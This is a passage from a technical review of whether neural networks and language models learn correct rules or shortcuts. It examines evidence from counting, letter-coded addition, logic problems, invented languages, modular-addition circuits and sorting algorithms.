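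Yehudai and colleagues then trained transformers on rows of up to 50 tokens and tested them on rows of up to 400. The error rose steeply as soon as the rows exceeded 50 tokens. They conclude that the networks had not learned a counting algorithm, but the networks had not been trained on positions past 50, so even one with a perfect counting rule might have failed. Chang and Bisk's experiment avoids this problem by numbering positions randomly, so its results are better evidence that networks had not learned a rule.

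Small language models also count badly in lists of familiar length. Yehudai and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 4 billion weights how often a number occurs in a list of 5 to 30 items, and required an immediate answer. The errors of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B grew sharply with the length of the list. Those of Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, which were trained on more code, mathematics or artificial logic problems, were much smaller but also grew. Lists of 30 items must be common in the training text of all four, so the errors do not come from a lookup table that lacks entries for unfamiliar lengths. The gradual rise fits an approximation or execution errors better. The test used only ten lists per setting, and these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

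Step-by-step reasoning did not fix Gemma 2 2B's counting errors. For longer lists, it often wrote a short Python program and made up the output because it could not run the code. When it went through a list item by item, it sometimes lost its place. In a list of 20 numbers that contained six 2s, it wrote down a 2 that was not there and answered 7. The extra 2 would explain the wrong answer, so the model may have copied the list wrongly but counted correctly. That favours an execution error (a correct rule applied to the wrong list) over a false rule about counting.

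### A counter with a slow leak

An LSTM that scores perfectly at twice the training length may still miscount on longer strings. Lan and colleagues tested LSTMs on much longer strings, each made of n a's followed by n b's. The network predicts each next symbol. Once the b's begin, it has to predict another b until there are as many b's as a's, and then predict the end of the string.

Lan and colleagues tried 3,360 training configurations and chose the network with the lowest error on a separate validation set. The network was trained on strings up to n = 21. It was correct for every n up to 72, but from n = 73 it accepted strings that were one b short. The validation set contained strings up to n = 71, so the choice of network depended partly on strings longer than those in training, though the weighting meant the longest ones had almost no effect.

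Plots of the network's memory showed a counter that rose with each a and fell with each b, rather than a table of the training strings, which would have failed at n = 22. The count was slightly off and dropped a little below zero towards the end of the string.

A simplified counter shows how this can happen. Suppose that at each step the memory keeps a fraction f of its value, then adds 1 for an a or subtracts 1 for a b. In an LSTM, f comes from a function that approaches 1 but never quite reaches it. One b before the end of the string, the counter should stand at 1. It actually stands at about

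1 − (1 − f)(n² − 1).

With f = 0.9999, this is 0.96 for n = 21, which is easy to tell from 0. For n = 73 it is 0.47, closer to 0 than to 1, so a network that rounds the value would end the string one b early. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because the real network has three memory values and its own step sizes. The leak grows with the square of the length, so it does no harm in training but leads to wrong answers on longer strings.

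The result favours the view that the network has learned the correct rule but applies it imprecisely. It counts up and down as it should, and its first error is the smallest possible one. The same string always produces that error, so it is not an occasional slip. This resembles the threshold account of Raju and Netrapalli, with the leak as the small inaccuracy that adds up. Someone who saw only the network's answers could also conclude that it had learned a false rule, one that permits one missing b in long strings.

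More training on short strings would do little to fix the leak. Lan and colleagues built an exact network by hand, setting some weights to 127. This brings f so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the network is correct for any n. The exact and leaky networks had the same training error to three decimal places, 0.358. A third network, which trained longer, reached 0.357, slightly better than the exact one. But it scored only 65% on strings up to n = 1,500, compared with 77% for the leaky network.

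Minimum description length favours the exact network where the usual objectives do not. The exact network has weights like 127, which incur a heavy L2 penalty because they are large but take few bits to encode because they are whole numbers. The best description-length score (lower is better) was about 3,900 near the exact network and 5,900 near the trained one.

Lan and colleagues already had the exact network, so this does not show that the principle would lead a learner to it. Ordinary training can't optimize the score, because the score jumps abruptly as the weights change. In an earlier study with Michal Geyer, the same researchers used an evolutionary search that altered networks and kept those with short descriptions, and it produced networks that were correct for strings of any length. The exact rule can therefore be learned from limited experience, but with a different learning method.

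### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, many people in China discovered that image generators often drew the wrong number of eggs when asked for 13. In *Generating 13 Eggs Stumps a Host of AIs*, a Shangyou News reporter asked the chatbot Doubao for 13 eggs and got 12 in neat rows. The chatbots Yuanbao and Qwen also made mistakes. *Why Are "13 Eggs" So Hard to Draw?* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026) reported a user's test of nine image models, of which only four drew 13 eggs at the first attempt. In *"AI Can't Draw 13 Eggs" Becomes a Trending Topic* (China National Radio, 2026), Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that common models get 30% to 50% of pictures with more than ten similar objects right at the first attempt.

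Both reports offer the same two explanations. One is that eggs in China usually come in cartons of 12, 16 or 30, so training pictures seldom show 13. Wang adds that 13 is a prime number, so 13 eggs can't fill a rectangle. The other is that most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it from the whole picture over many steps. They don't draw eggs one at a time, so they have no step to repeat 13 times and don't keep a count.

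Wang advises asking for eggs scattered on a table instead of in a box, which would also help separate the two explanations. If the carton is the problem, a model should draw 13 scattered eggs about as reliably as 12. If the model cannot count, it should do badly even with 12, because there is no carton to set the number. None of the three reports includes this comparison, although China National Radio printed one generated picture of 13 scattered eggs.

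Some of the errors suggest that the carton isn't the whole explanation. Doubao also failed to draw 14 roses and 14 basketballs, and 14 is not prime. When the reporter asked for 14 eggs after the failed picture of 13, Doubao's reply described adding one egg to the previous version, but the new picture had 13. The previous picture had 12, so Doubao may have correctly added one egg to a picture it had miscounted.

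Scattered objects are also harder to draw in the right number. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine image systems scored 0.45 on average when the prompt asked for a grid and 0.32 when it asked for a random arrangement, where 1 is a perfect count. Objects placed at random can land on the same spot and merge. If n objects fall independently on a surface with room for M, the expected loss is about n(n − 1)/(2M), or 0.78 of an egg for 13 eggs on a table with room for 100. A model could therefore fail the scattered test even if it had no bias towards cartons and started with the right number.

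In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran a better controlled test with many kinds of everyday objects. They kept the starting noise the same, changed only the number in the prompt, and had people count the objects in the pictures. For requests between 2 and 8, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed. The table shows the results for larger numbers. A model whose output didn't depend on the requested number would score about 50% in the first column, and one whose counts centered on the right number but varied widely would score 72% to 80%.

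| Model | Larger request gives more objects, 12–25 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 47% | 0% |
| SD3.5-Medium | 57% | 4% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 78% | 21% |

The last two models behave as if they have an approximate sense of number that extends at least to 25. The first two track the number only up to about ten, which looks more like using a lookup table that ends there. None of the four behaves as if it has a counting rule.

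SD3.5-Medium can distinguish large numbers and draw many objects, so its failures have another cause. Yue and Vance could recover the order of two large numbers from the model's encoding of the prompt 89% of the time. When they started image generation from a blurred grid with the right number of objects, people found the requested count in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% when the model was given only words. Describing the rows and columns in words barely helped, which casts doubt on the newspapers' other advice, to ask for 13 eggs in rows of 5, 4 and 4.

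More training does not seem to teach image models to connect the requested number with how many objects they draw. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025), larger models and more training data did not improve counts and sometimes made them worse. Yue and Vance trained SD3.5-Medium further on 1,653 of its own pictures, labelled with the correct counts from 12 to 30. It learned to draw up to about 12 objects, the most common number in those pictures. When people counted the objects, they found that beyond 12 the model followed the requested number no more reliably than a copy trained on shuffled labels.

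## Does the rule carry over to new forms? Evidence from symbols and logic

The counting experiments mostly made familiar inputs longer. A problem can also fall outside the training domain if it stays the same size but changes form. A person who can add 1,996 and 126 can also add them when they are written in a simple code that someone has explained, or when they appear in a story. If a network has learned a rule in this abstract way, it should still apply the rule when the symbols or wording change, or when another pattern that always accompanied the rule in training no longer holds. If it has instead learned how certain symbols usually go together, it should have little basis for answering when the symbols are new.

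### Sums written in letters

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, replaced the ten digits with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c. In this code, 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt gives a complete addition table for the letters (c + c = dr, for example, because 9 + 9 = 18), the column method with carrying, and two worked sums. It does not mention digits, and a model needs no knowledge of numbers to follow it.

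The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, on numbers of up to 20 digits.

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.2 | 11.0 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorized patterns and have not learned the rules of addition. But two of their summary claims do not match their latest results. They still write in the abstract that accuracy with letters falls to 7.5% or less, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, got more than half of the letter sums right. The last model in the table, a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, did only somewhat better than Llama 3.1 8B with digits but far better with letters.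 All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The paper's other claim is that stating the rules lowers performance. In a separate test with ordinary digits, the prompt explained the column method and gave worked examples, and another language model judged whether the answers handled carries correctly. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers judged to do so fell from 74% without the explanation to between 38% and 55% with it, depending on the prompt. The abstract reports an average loss of 81.2%, while the conclusion reports a loss of "up to 81.2%". But no model in the results table lost more than 45 percentage points, and Llama 3.2 11B gained slightly with one of the prompts. The paper also reports an average fall of 81.23 points from digits to letters, so the abstract and conclusion may mistakenly use that figure.

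Stated rules seem to have hurt most of these small models. Yan and colleagues think the rules conflict with the patterns the models rely on. A simpler explanation is that a written procedure adds steps, and each step can fail. When Qwen2.5-7B first explained addition in its own words, it did about as well as it did without any explanation. Barman and colleagues found that a stated procedure helped a larger model with very long numbers.

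Yan and colleagues also report over 1,700 cases in which a model gave different answers to A + B and B + A, although order makes no difference in addition. Most of the models ran with a setting that adds randomness to their output, so they would sometimes give two different answers to the same sum. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one of the two orders right in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of cases. Different answers are evidence that a model has not learned the rule only if they are more common for A + B and B + A than for two attempts at A + B.

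Further training gives better evidence that the models' skill depends on the symbols. After practice on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 83% to 97% with digits but fell from 0.6% to 0% with letters. Practice on letter sums raised its score with letters to 31% but lowered its score with digits to 0%. If the model used one rule for both kinds of sum, practice on one should have helped with the other. The 0% score with digits is suspicious, though, because the model may have begun to answer every question in letters, which would count as wrong even if the sum was right.

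### False arithmetic that spreads to stories and pictures

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, reached a more favourable conclusion by teaching models wrong arithmetic. Ordinary test problems may resemble a model's training text, but hardly any text consistently uses 4 + 6 = 13, so a model that answers by such a rule must have learned it in the experiment.

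One version redefined addition as a + b + k, where k was 3, 5 or 7. Subtraction became a − b − k so that it still undid addition. Language models with 3 to 8 billion weights were trained on about 3,000 bare calculations in symbols or words, such as "4 + 6" or "4 plus 6". The models were then asked about a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more. A model that applies the new rule with k = 3 should answer 13.

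The models largely applied the false rules to word problems. In another version, each digit took the value of the next (1 became 2, 2 became 3, and so on, with 9 becoming 1), and accuracy on word problems, scored by the false rule, was generally over 80%. The models also applied the false rules to pictures of calculations, although the misleading examples contained only text. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 91.5% of the pictures by the false rule, compared with 96.0% by the correct rule before the misleading training. For LLaVa-NeXT-8B, the figures were 57.8% and 72.6%.

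This spread suggests that the models use a shared, abstract form of the calculation. The false examples contained no farmers or cows. If a model answered such stories using separate patterns learned for stories, the new training would not have changed those patterns, and the model would still have answered 10. Chen and colleagues also made the models answer immediately, so they could not first write out "4 + 6 =" and turn the story into a calculation they had practised. Work on models' internal activity also supports a separate step of abstraction. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), copying activity from a multiplication problem stated with letters made a model multiply in a concrete addition problem.

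The abstract part may be smaller than a full rule for addition. A model that adds as usual and then adds 3 would only need to recognize which operation the story requires. The numbers in the stories also came from the range used in training, so success on the stories does not show that the rule extends to larger numbers. Qwen3-32B, for instance, often failed on very long numbers in Barman and colleagues' tests even when it had the correct formula.

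The same false rule does not always carry over from calculations to stories. When Chen and colleagues trained only the earlier layers of Phi-3, it learned the false calculations about as well as before but mostly failed to apply them to stories. The gap in accuracy between calculations and stories reached 80 percentage points. With a more complicated rule, a² + b, the gap was 20 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 62 points for one with 3 billion.

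These results are compatible with those of Yan and colleagues, because a story changes only the wording around a sum, while the letter code replaces the digits. Qwen2.5-7B even did better when Yan and colleagues put ordinary sums into short stories, with its accuracy on nine-digit numbers rising from 79% to 93%. The models' arithmetic seems to carry over to new wording much more easily than to new symbols for the digits.

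### When a prompt breaks one of two rules

Another test is to train a network on data that always follows two rules, then break one rule and see whether the network still follows the other. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come before the b's. After the network learns to continue such strings, the experimenters give it a beginning like bbaab, which already breaks the order rule. The network can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal by adding one a, which gives bbaaba.

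This test is demanding because an a never follows a b in training, so the network has to output a symbol that has always been wrong at that point. The table shows the percentage of broken prompts after which the networks obeyed the remaining rule, averaged over five training runs. Chance is the score from picking every symbol at random. The last column gives the transformer's score for the same rule on ordinary prompts.

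| Rule still possible to obey | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Transformer, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50 | 86 | 59 | 45 | 39 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50 | 100 | 96 | 7 | 16 |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15 | 38 | 30 | 66 | 100 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | Alphabetical order | 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
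| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 13 | 54 | 64 | 98 | 97 |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13 | 100 | 68 | 98 | 100 |

The failures in the first two rows don't show that a rule failed to carry over, because the transformer had not learned that rule for ordinary prompts either. Mészáros and colleagues point out that transformers are known to struggle with telling odd from even numbers of symbols. The third row is more informative because all three networks followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts. After a broken prompt, they followed the remaining rule between 30% and 66% of the time. These scores are somewhat inflated, since Mészáros and colleagues chose the highest accuracy each network reached during training.

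It is also unclear what the right answer to a broken prompt is. The training data contain no strings that begin with bbaab, so "keep the numbers equal" and "stop at once" fit the data equally well. Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation p of the training data D and weights it by

weight(p) ∝ 2^(−K(p)) × p(D),

where K(p) is the length in bits of the shortest program for p, and p(D) is the probability that p gives to the data. The learner then averages the explanations' predictions for the broken prompt. Explanations that agree on all the training data keep the same relative weights however much data there is, so the preference for short programs has to decide between them. This is the principle of minimum description length in a softer form. Nobody can compute the ideal learner, but the transformer did learn the simpler rule first. Partway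 through training it favoured strings with the a's before the b's, and only later those with equal numbers.

People also find the task hard. In a small pilot study, volunteers who saw three example strings and then completed broken ones did better than chance but worse than the best network in both languages tested. A learner can therefore do badly on broken prompts for reasons other than lacking the rule.

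### Two samples of the same logic problems

Networks can fail to apply a logical rule to new problems even when the symbols, the wording and the range of problems stay the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, on short logic problems. Each lists some facts ("Alice is smart. Alice is cautious."), some rules ("If smart and cautious, sad.") and a query ("Alice is sad"). The network has to decide whether the query follows from the facts and rules. The hardest problems take six steps of reasoning.

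Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT network by hand so that each layer performed one step of reasoning, and this network solved every problem of up to ten steps. Lack of capacity therefore could not explain a failure by BERT on these problems.

The training problems came from two methods. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which queries are true. The "labels first" method decides at random which statements will be true and then picks facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem, but how often a given problem appears depends on the method. The table shows the trained networks' accuracy in percent, by number of reasoning steps.

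| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this. A network trained on the mixture scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a third sample in which queries had more alternative proofs.

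Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a problem. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a query is more likely to be true when there are many rules. In the "rules first" sample, about half of the queries were true in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80. A network can therefore guess well from the number of rules alone. This relationship differs between the samples, so a network that learns to rely on it in one sample will guess badly on the other.

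To check that BERT used this cue, they built a version of the "rules first" sample in which true and false queries were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% without the cue. A new network trained without the cue scored 68.1% on the "labels first" problems, compared with 57.3% for the original.

This cue explains only part of the failure, since 68.1% is still a poor score. Other cues are harder to remove. In the "rules first" sample, 90.8% of queries are true when a problem has 15 facts. The share rises to 97.5% if the rules and facts also average between 2.65 and 2.75 statements in length, and to 99.1% if there are exactly 58 rules. Balancing the sample for even this one combination would require generating at least 56 times as many problems.

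Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT learned statistical features instead of how to reason. This fits the results for the network trained on "labels first" problems, which failed on the other sample even at one step. The reason may be that, for most statements in these problems, the program first writes a rule whose conditions are all true if the statement is true and all false if it is false. A network could often get the answer by checking a single condition, which would not work on "rules first" problems.

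The network trained on "rules first" problems, by contrast, was almost perfect on both samples up to two steps and got worse only as the chains became longer. A network relying only on statistical cues would probably have failed on short chains too. This network may have learned a correct procedure that works for a few steps and guessed beyond that, much as Charton and Narayanan's networks could perform only a limited number of steps in each loop.

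### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Logical form should also matter more than content. Consider two arguments:

- All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. Therefore, whales are mammals.
- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore, penguins can fly.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept arguments with true conclusions that don't follow from the premises, and to reject arguments with false conclusions that do. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same tendency, known as belief bias, in language models.

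*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured how belief affects logical judgment in 14 models, using 160 syllogisms, or arguments from two premises to a conclusion. The logically correct answer matched the believable one in 82 syllogisms and conflicted with it in 78. Twelve models did better when the two matched, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The difference was less than 2 points for the best models but reached 46.9 for the weaker ones. The best models could therefore judge an argument's form almost equally well whatever its content.

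The large differences among weaker models may not all come from belief. Only 38 of the 160 conclusions were believable, and the study grouped abstract conclusions with the unbelievable ones, so the group in which logic and belief agree contains 44 more invalid arguments than the other group. A model that called every argument invalid would score over 50 points higher on that group, so a model that tends to answer "invalid" could appear strongly biased by belief.

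### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the rule and scored the network against it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead started from wrong answers and searched for rules that would produce them. They used ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

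LeGris and colleagues gave a language model a program that carries out the correct rule, along with one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. This worked for 49.1% of people's wrong attempts, 51.5% of those by Qwen3.5-27B, and 54.4% to 62.8% of those by GPT-OSS-120B, depending on how much reasoning that model did.

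In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that picks out the rightmost shape instead. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the human errors that the method could reproduce matched programs that fit some of the examples but not all. Another 1.7% matched programs that fit every example. Among puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong, the shares for Qwen3.5-27B were 40.0% and 6.7%.

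For both people and models, the most common error was performing the right operation with the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This error can be described as a false rule ("colour the rightmost shape red") or as a correct rule misapplied (colouring the odd one out, but choosing it by the wrong feature), and the programs are consistent with both descriptions.

The programs for wrong answers also tended to be shorter than the correct ones. The method could never make a program longer, so LeGris and colleagues compared these programs with ones that the same procedure produced for correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B's errors matched programs that were 29.3% shorter than these controls at low reasoning effort and 18.6% shorter at high effort. Models seem to use simpler rules when they reason less. They can also use rules that are too complicated, which this method would tend to miss.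 In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave a long rule about the smallest repeating pattern in each row and column, which produced the right grids but didn't resemble the intended idea.

These programs are weaker evidence than the three rules that describe Charton's greatest-common-divisor networks. Those rules predict the networks' answers to new pairs of numbers, whereas LeGris and colleagues already knew the wrong answer when they searched for a program to match it. They often found several candidates, with a median of two programs for each distinct wrong answer people gave. They therefore refer only to the rule a solver may have used. One could test a program by running it on another grid and checking whether the model that made the original error gives the same wrong answer as the program.

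### Rules for invented languages

Researchers can also describe a new rule to a model in words, without giving examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models and asked them to write in those languages. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. The researchers chose rules for which relying on such patterns would lead to wrong answers.

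In one test, GPT-4o was given a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When it was asked for an ordinary English story, these pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When it was told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57%. Both prompts included the list, so the model was not just repeating what it had read.

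In the hardest tests, models had to translate between two invented languages under about 15 rules at once. In the first language, the ending -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. All the models produced translations closer to the correct one than random strings of letters were, and Qwen with its reasoning mode on sometimes got it exactly right.

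The models did much worse when the correct translation used numbers and punctuation marks absent from the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. This is good evidence that some models can apply a rule in a form they have never seen, but the ability depends heavily on the symbols. Because the prompt stated the rules in full, the results do not show that the models would work out such rules from examples, as a network trained on sums has to do.

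### Reading the symbols or lacking the rule

A model that knows a rule may still fail with new symbols because it has trouble reading them. Yan and colleagues wrote sums in letters with no spaces between them. Models usually split numbers into tokens in a regular way, but a string like "dcce" has no natural dividing points, and one token may cover several letters. The model then has to work out which letters the token contains before it can add. The prompt also gave the models the rule, in the form of the addition table and the column method. The objection about reading new symbols does not apply to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which both samples used the same words and sentence patterns, or to that of Mészáros and colleagues, which used the same few symbols throughout.

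Zimmerman and colleagues found that the invented languages the models did worst on were roughly those whose text splits into the most tokens. Writing in rare letter pairs involves only one main rule, but it was harder for the models than adding an irrelevant second verb with a special ending to each clause, which involves two or three. This comparison is only suggestive because it uses a single sample text per language.

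As a further check, the table compares Yan and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on letter sums of different lengths, in percent, with 0.745ⁿ. This formula assumes that errors are independent and that each of the n columns in a sum comes out right 74.5% of the time. The table's last column covers sums that used ordinary digits with exchanged values, so that 0 stands for 1, for example.

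| Digits per number | Ordinary sums | Letter sums | 0.745ⁿ for the middle length | Digits with exchanged values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 1.3 |
| 4–6 | 79.0 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| 7–9 | 73.6 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 10–12 | 72.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| 13–16 | 68.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 18–20 | 60.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A single failure rate of about one column in four fits the results on letter sums of every length. A model that follows the column method but sometimes misreads a letter or makes a slip would produce this pattern, while a model that had only memorized certain sums would not. However, the fit may be specific to these runs. In another table in the same paper, the same model scores 29% on letter sums of one to three digits and 0.07% on those of four to six, a much steeper fall than a constant failure rate would produce.

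The digits with exchanged values count against the reading explanation, because the model did far worse with them than with letters even though they are as easy to read as any number. It may have ignored the new values and added the digits as usual, like the models that gave decimal answers to sums in base 9. If so, letters partly make up for being hard to read because the model has no usual sum to fall back on.

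*Semantic Deception* (2025) gives models a sum of three to five digits in made-up symbols, with a dictionary, and they have to translate it into ordinary digits before they add. An experimenter could score the translation and the addition separately to find where a model goes wrong. If it translates correctly but gives a wrong total, the translation did not cause the error. If it translates wrongly but correctly adds the numbers it wrote down, it has applied the right rule to the wrong input.

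## Is the correct rule inside the network? Evidence from interpretation and repair

Scoring a model's translation and addition separately measures only its output, but researchers can also examine its weights and internal activity. If the network has the correct rule and fails for another reason, they should be able to find the parts that carry out the rule and show that the answers depend on them. They should also be able to restore correct answers by changing a different part, such as the one that reads the digits. If the network has only a false rule, changes that leave that rule intact should not correct its answers.

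### Adding by rotation

The best-known rule researchers have found inside a network is for addition on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on the same operation with 113 in place of 12. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own token, and the training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

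The networks turned addition into rotation. A network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents the point by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines the coordinates of two numbers as in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network needs no extra step to take the remainder. It gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several circles, each with its own k. This cosine is largest when c is the right answer, but on a single circle some wrong answer always scores within 0.2% of the right one. The main network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The high-scoring wrong answers differ between circles, so only the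 right answer scores high on all five.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network's answers depend on the circles in its weights by removing parts of the calculation. The network's error rose greatly when they removed any one of the five circles from the scores, and fell by 70% when they kept only the five circles. When they blocked the circles' route from the last layer of units to the answer, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

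The training history is more relevant to wrong answers. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delay is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the five circles formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, before the answers to new pairs improved. During that time the network also contained memorized answers to the training pairs. Accuracy on new pairs rose when weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, removed the memorized answers.

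The network therefore had much of the correct rule for thousands of epochs while it still gave wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the five circles in the scores, the error began to fall before the intact network's error on new pairs did, which is good evidence that a correct rule can be present but hidden. However, the new pairs contained only numbers the network had seen in training, and larger numbers had no tokens, so this case lies inside the training domain.

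Correct answers can also come from a different calculation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them average the two points on the circle (the "Pizza" method) instead of adding their angles (the "Clock" method). The midpoint normally shows the direction of the answer, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums are different. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that some can give the answer where others fail. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4% right.

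The score of an answer c on one Pizza circle is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

while the Clock score lacks the first factor. For the network that averaged, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That network used fixed attention. A standard transformer, whose attention depends on the input and can therefore multiply quantities, used the Clock method.

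The scores behind a network's answers can show which calculation it uses even when the answers cannot. But Clock and Pizza may not be two separate rules. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies the different versions.

### Two ways to sort a list

Researchers can use sorting to test whether different calculations fail differently outside the training domain. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The network writes the smallest number, then repeatedly finds the next larger one, which requires only a single layer. The networks had no position labels, so untrained labels could not hurt their performance on longer lists.

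All the networks learned to sort 16 numbers, but each used one of two algorithms. Gatmiry and colleagues told the algorithms apart by switching off the attention in the second layer, after which accuracy almost always either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. The single-stage networks, which needed only the first layer's attention, got worse on longer lists, while the two-stage networks, which needed attention in both layers, sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

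The single-stage networks have trouble with numbers that are close together. Their attention spreads over several of the next larger numbers, and the later parts of the network have to pick the right one. For K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1)/(K + 1).

With N = 256, the average gap between neighboring numbers in sorted order is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, about 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 when the list contains every number. Single-stage networks fail on a shuffled run of consecutive numbers even when the list is short. Random training lists almost never have this form, much as the random sums of Saxton and colleagues almost never contained seven ones. The flaw therefore already exists in the training domain, and longer lists expose it because their numbers are closer together.

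In the two-stage networks, the first layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current one and the chosen one. At ordinary gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

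Random starting weights determine which algorithm a network learns, and small changes to their size can be decisive. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first, and that if the first layer solves the task alone, the second has nothing left to learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly explains the circles in modular addition by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features prevail because of favourable starting weights.

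The algorithm that fails here is the simpler one, as simplicity bias would suggest, but simpler algorithms do not always do worse on long lists. When the task was to find only the smallest number, the single-stage networks did better on them. When each layer had two attention heads instead of one, all the networks sorted long lists, whether or not they used the second layer.

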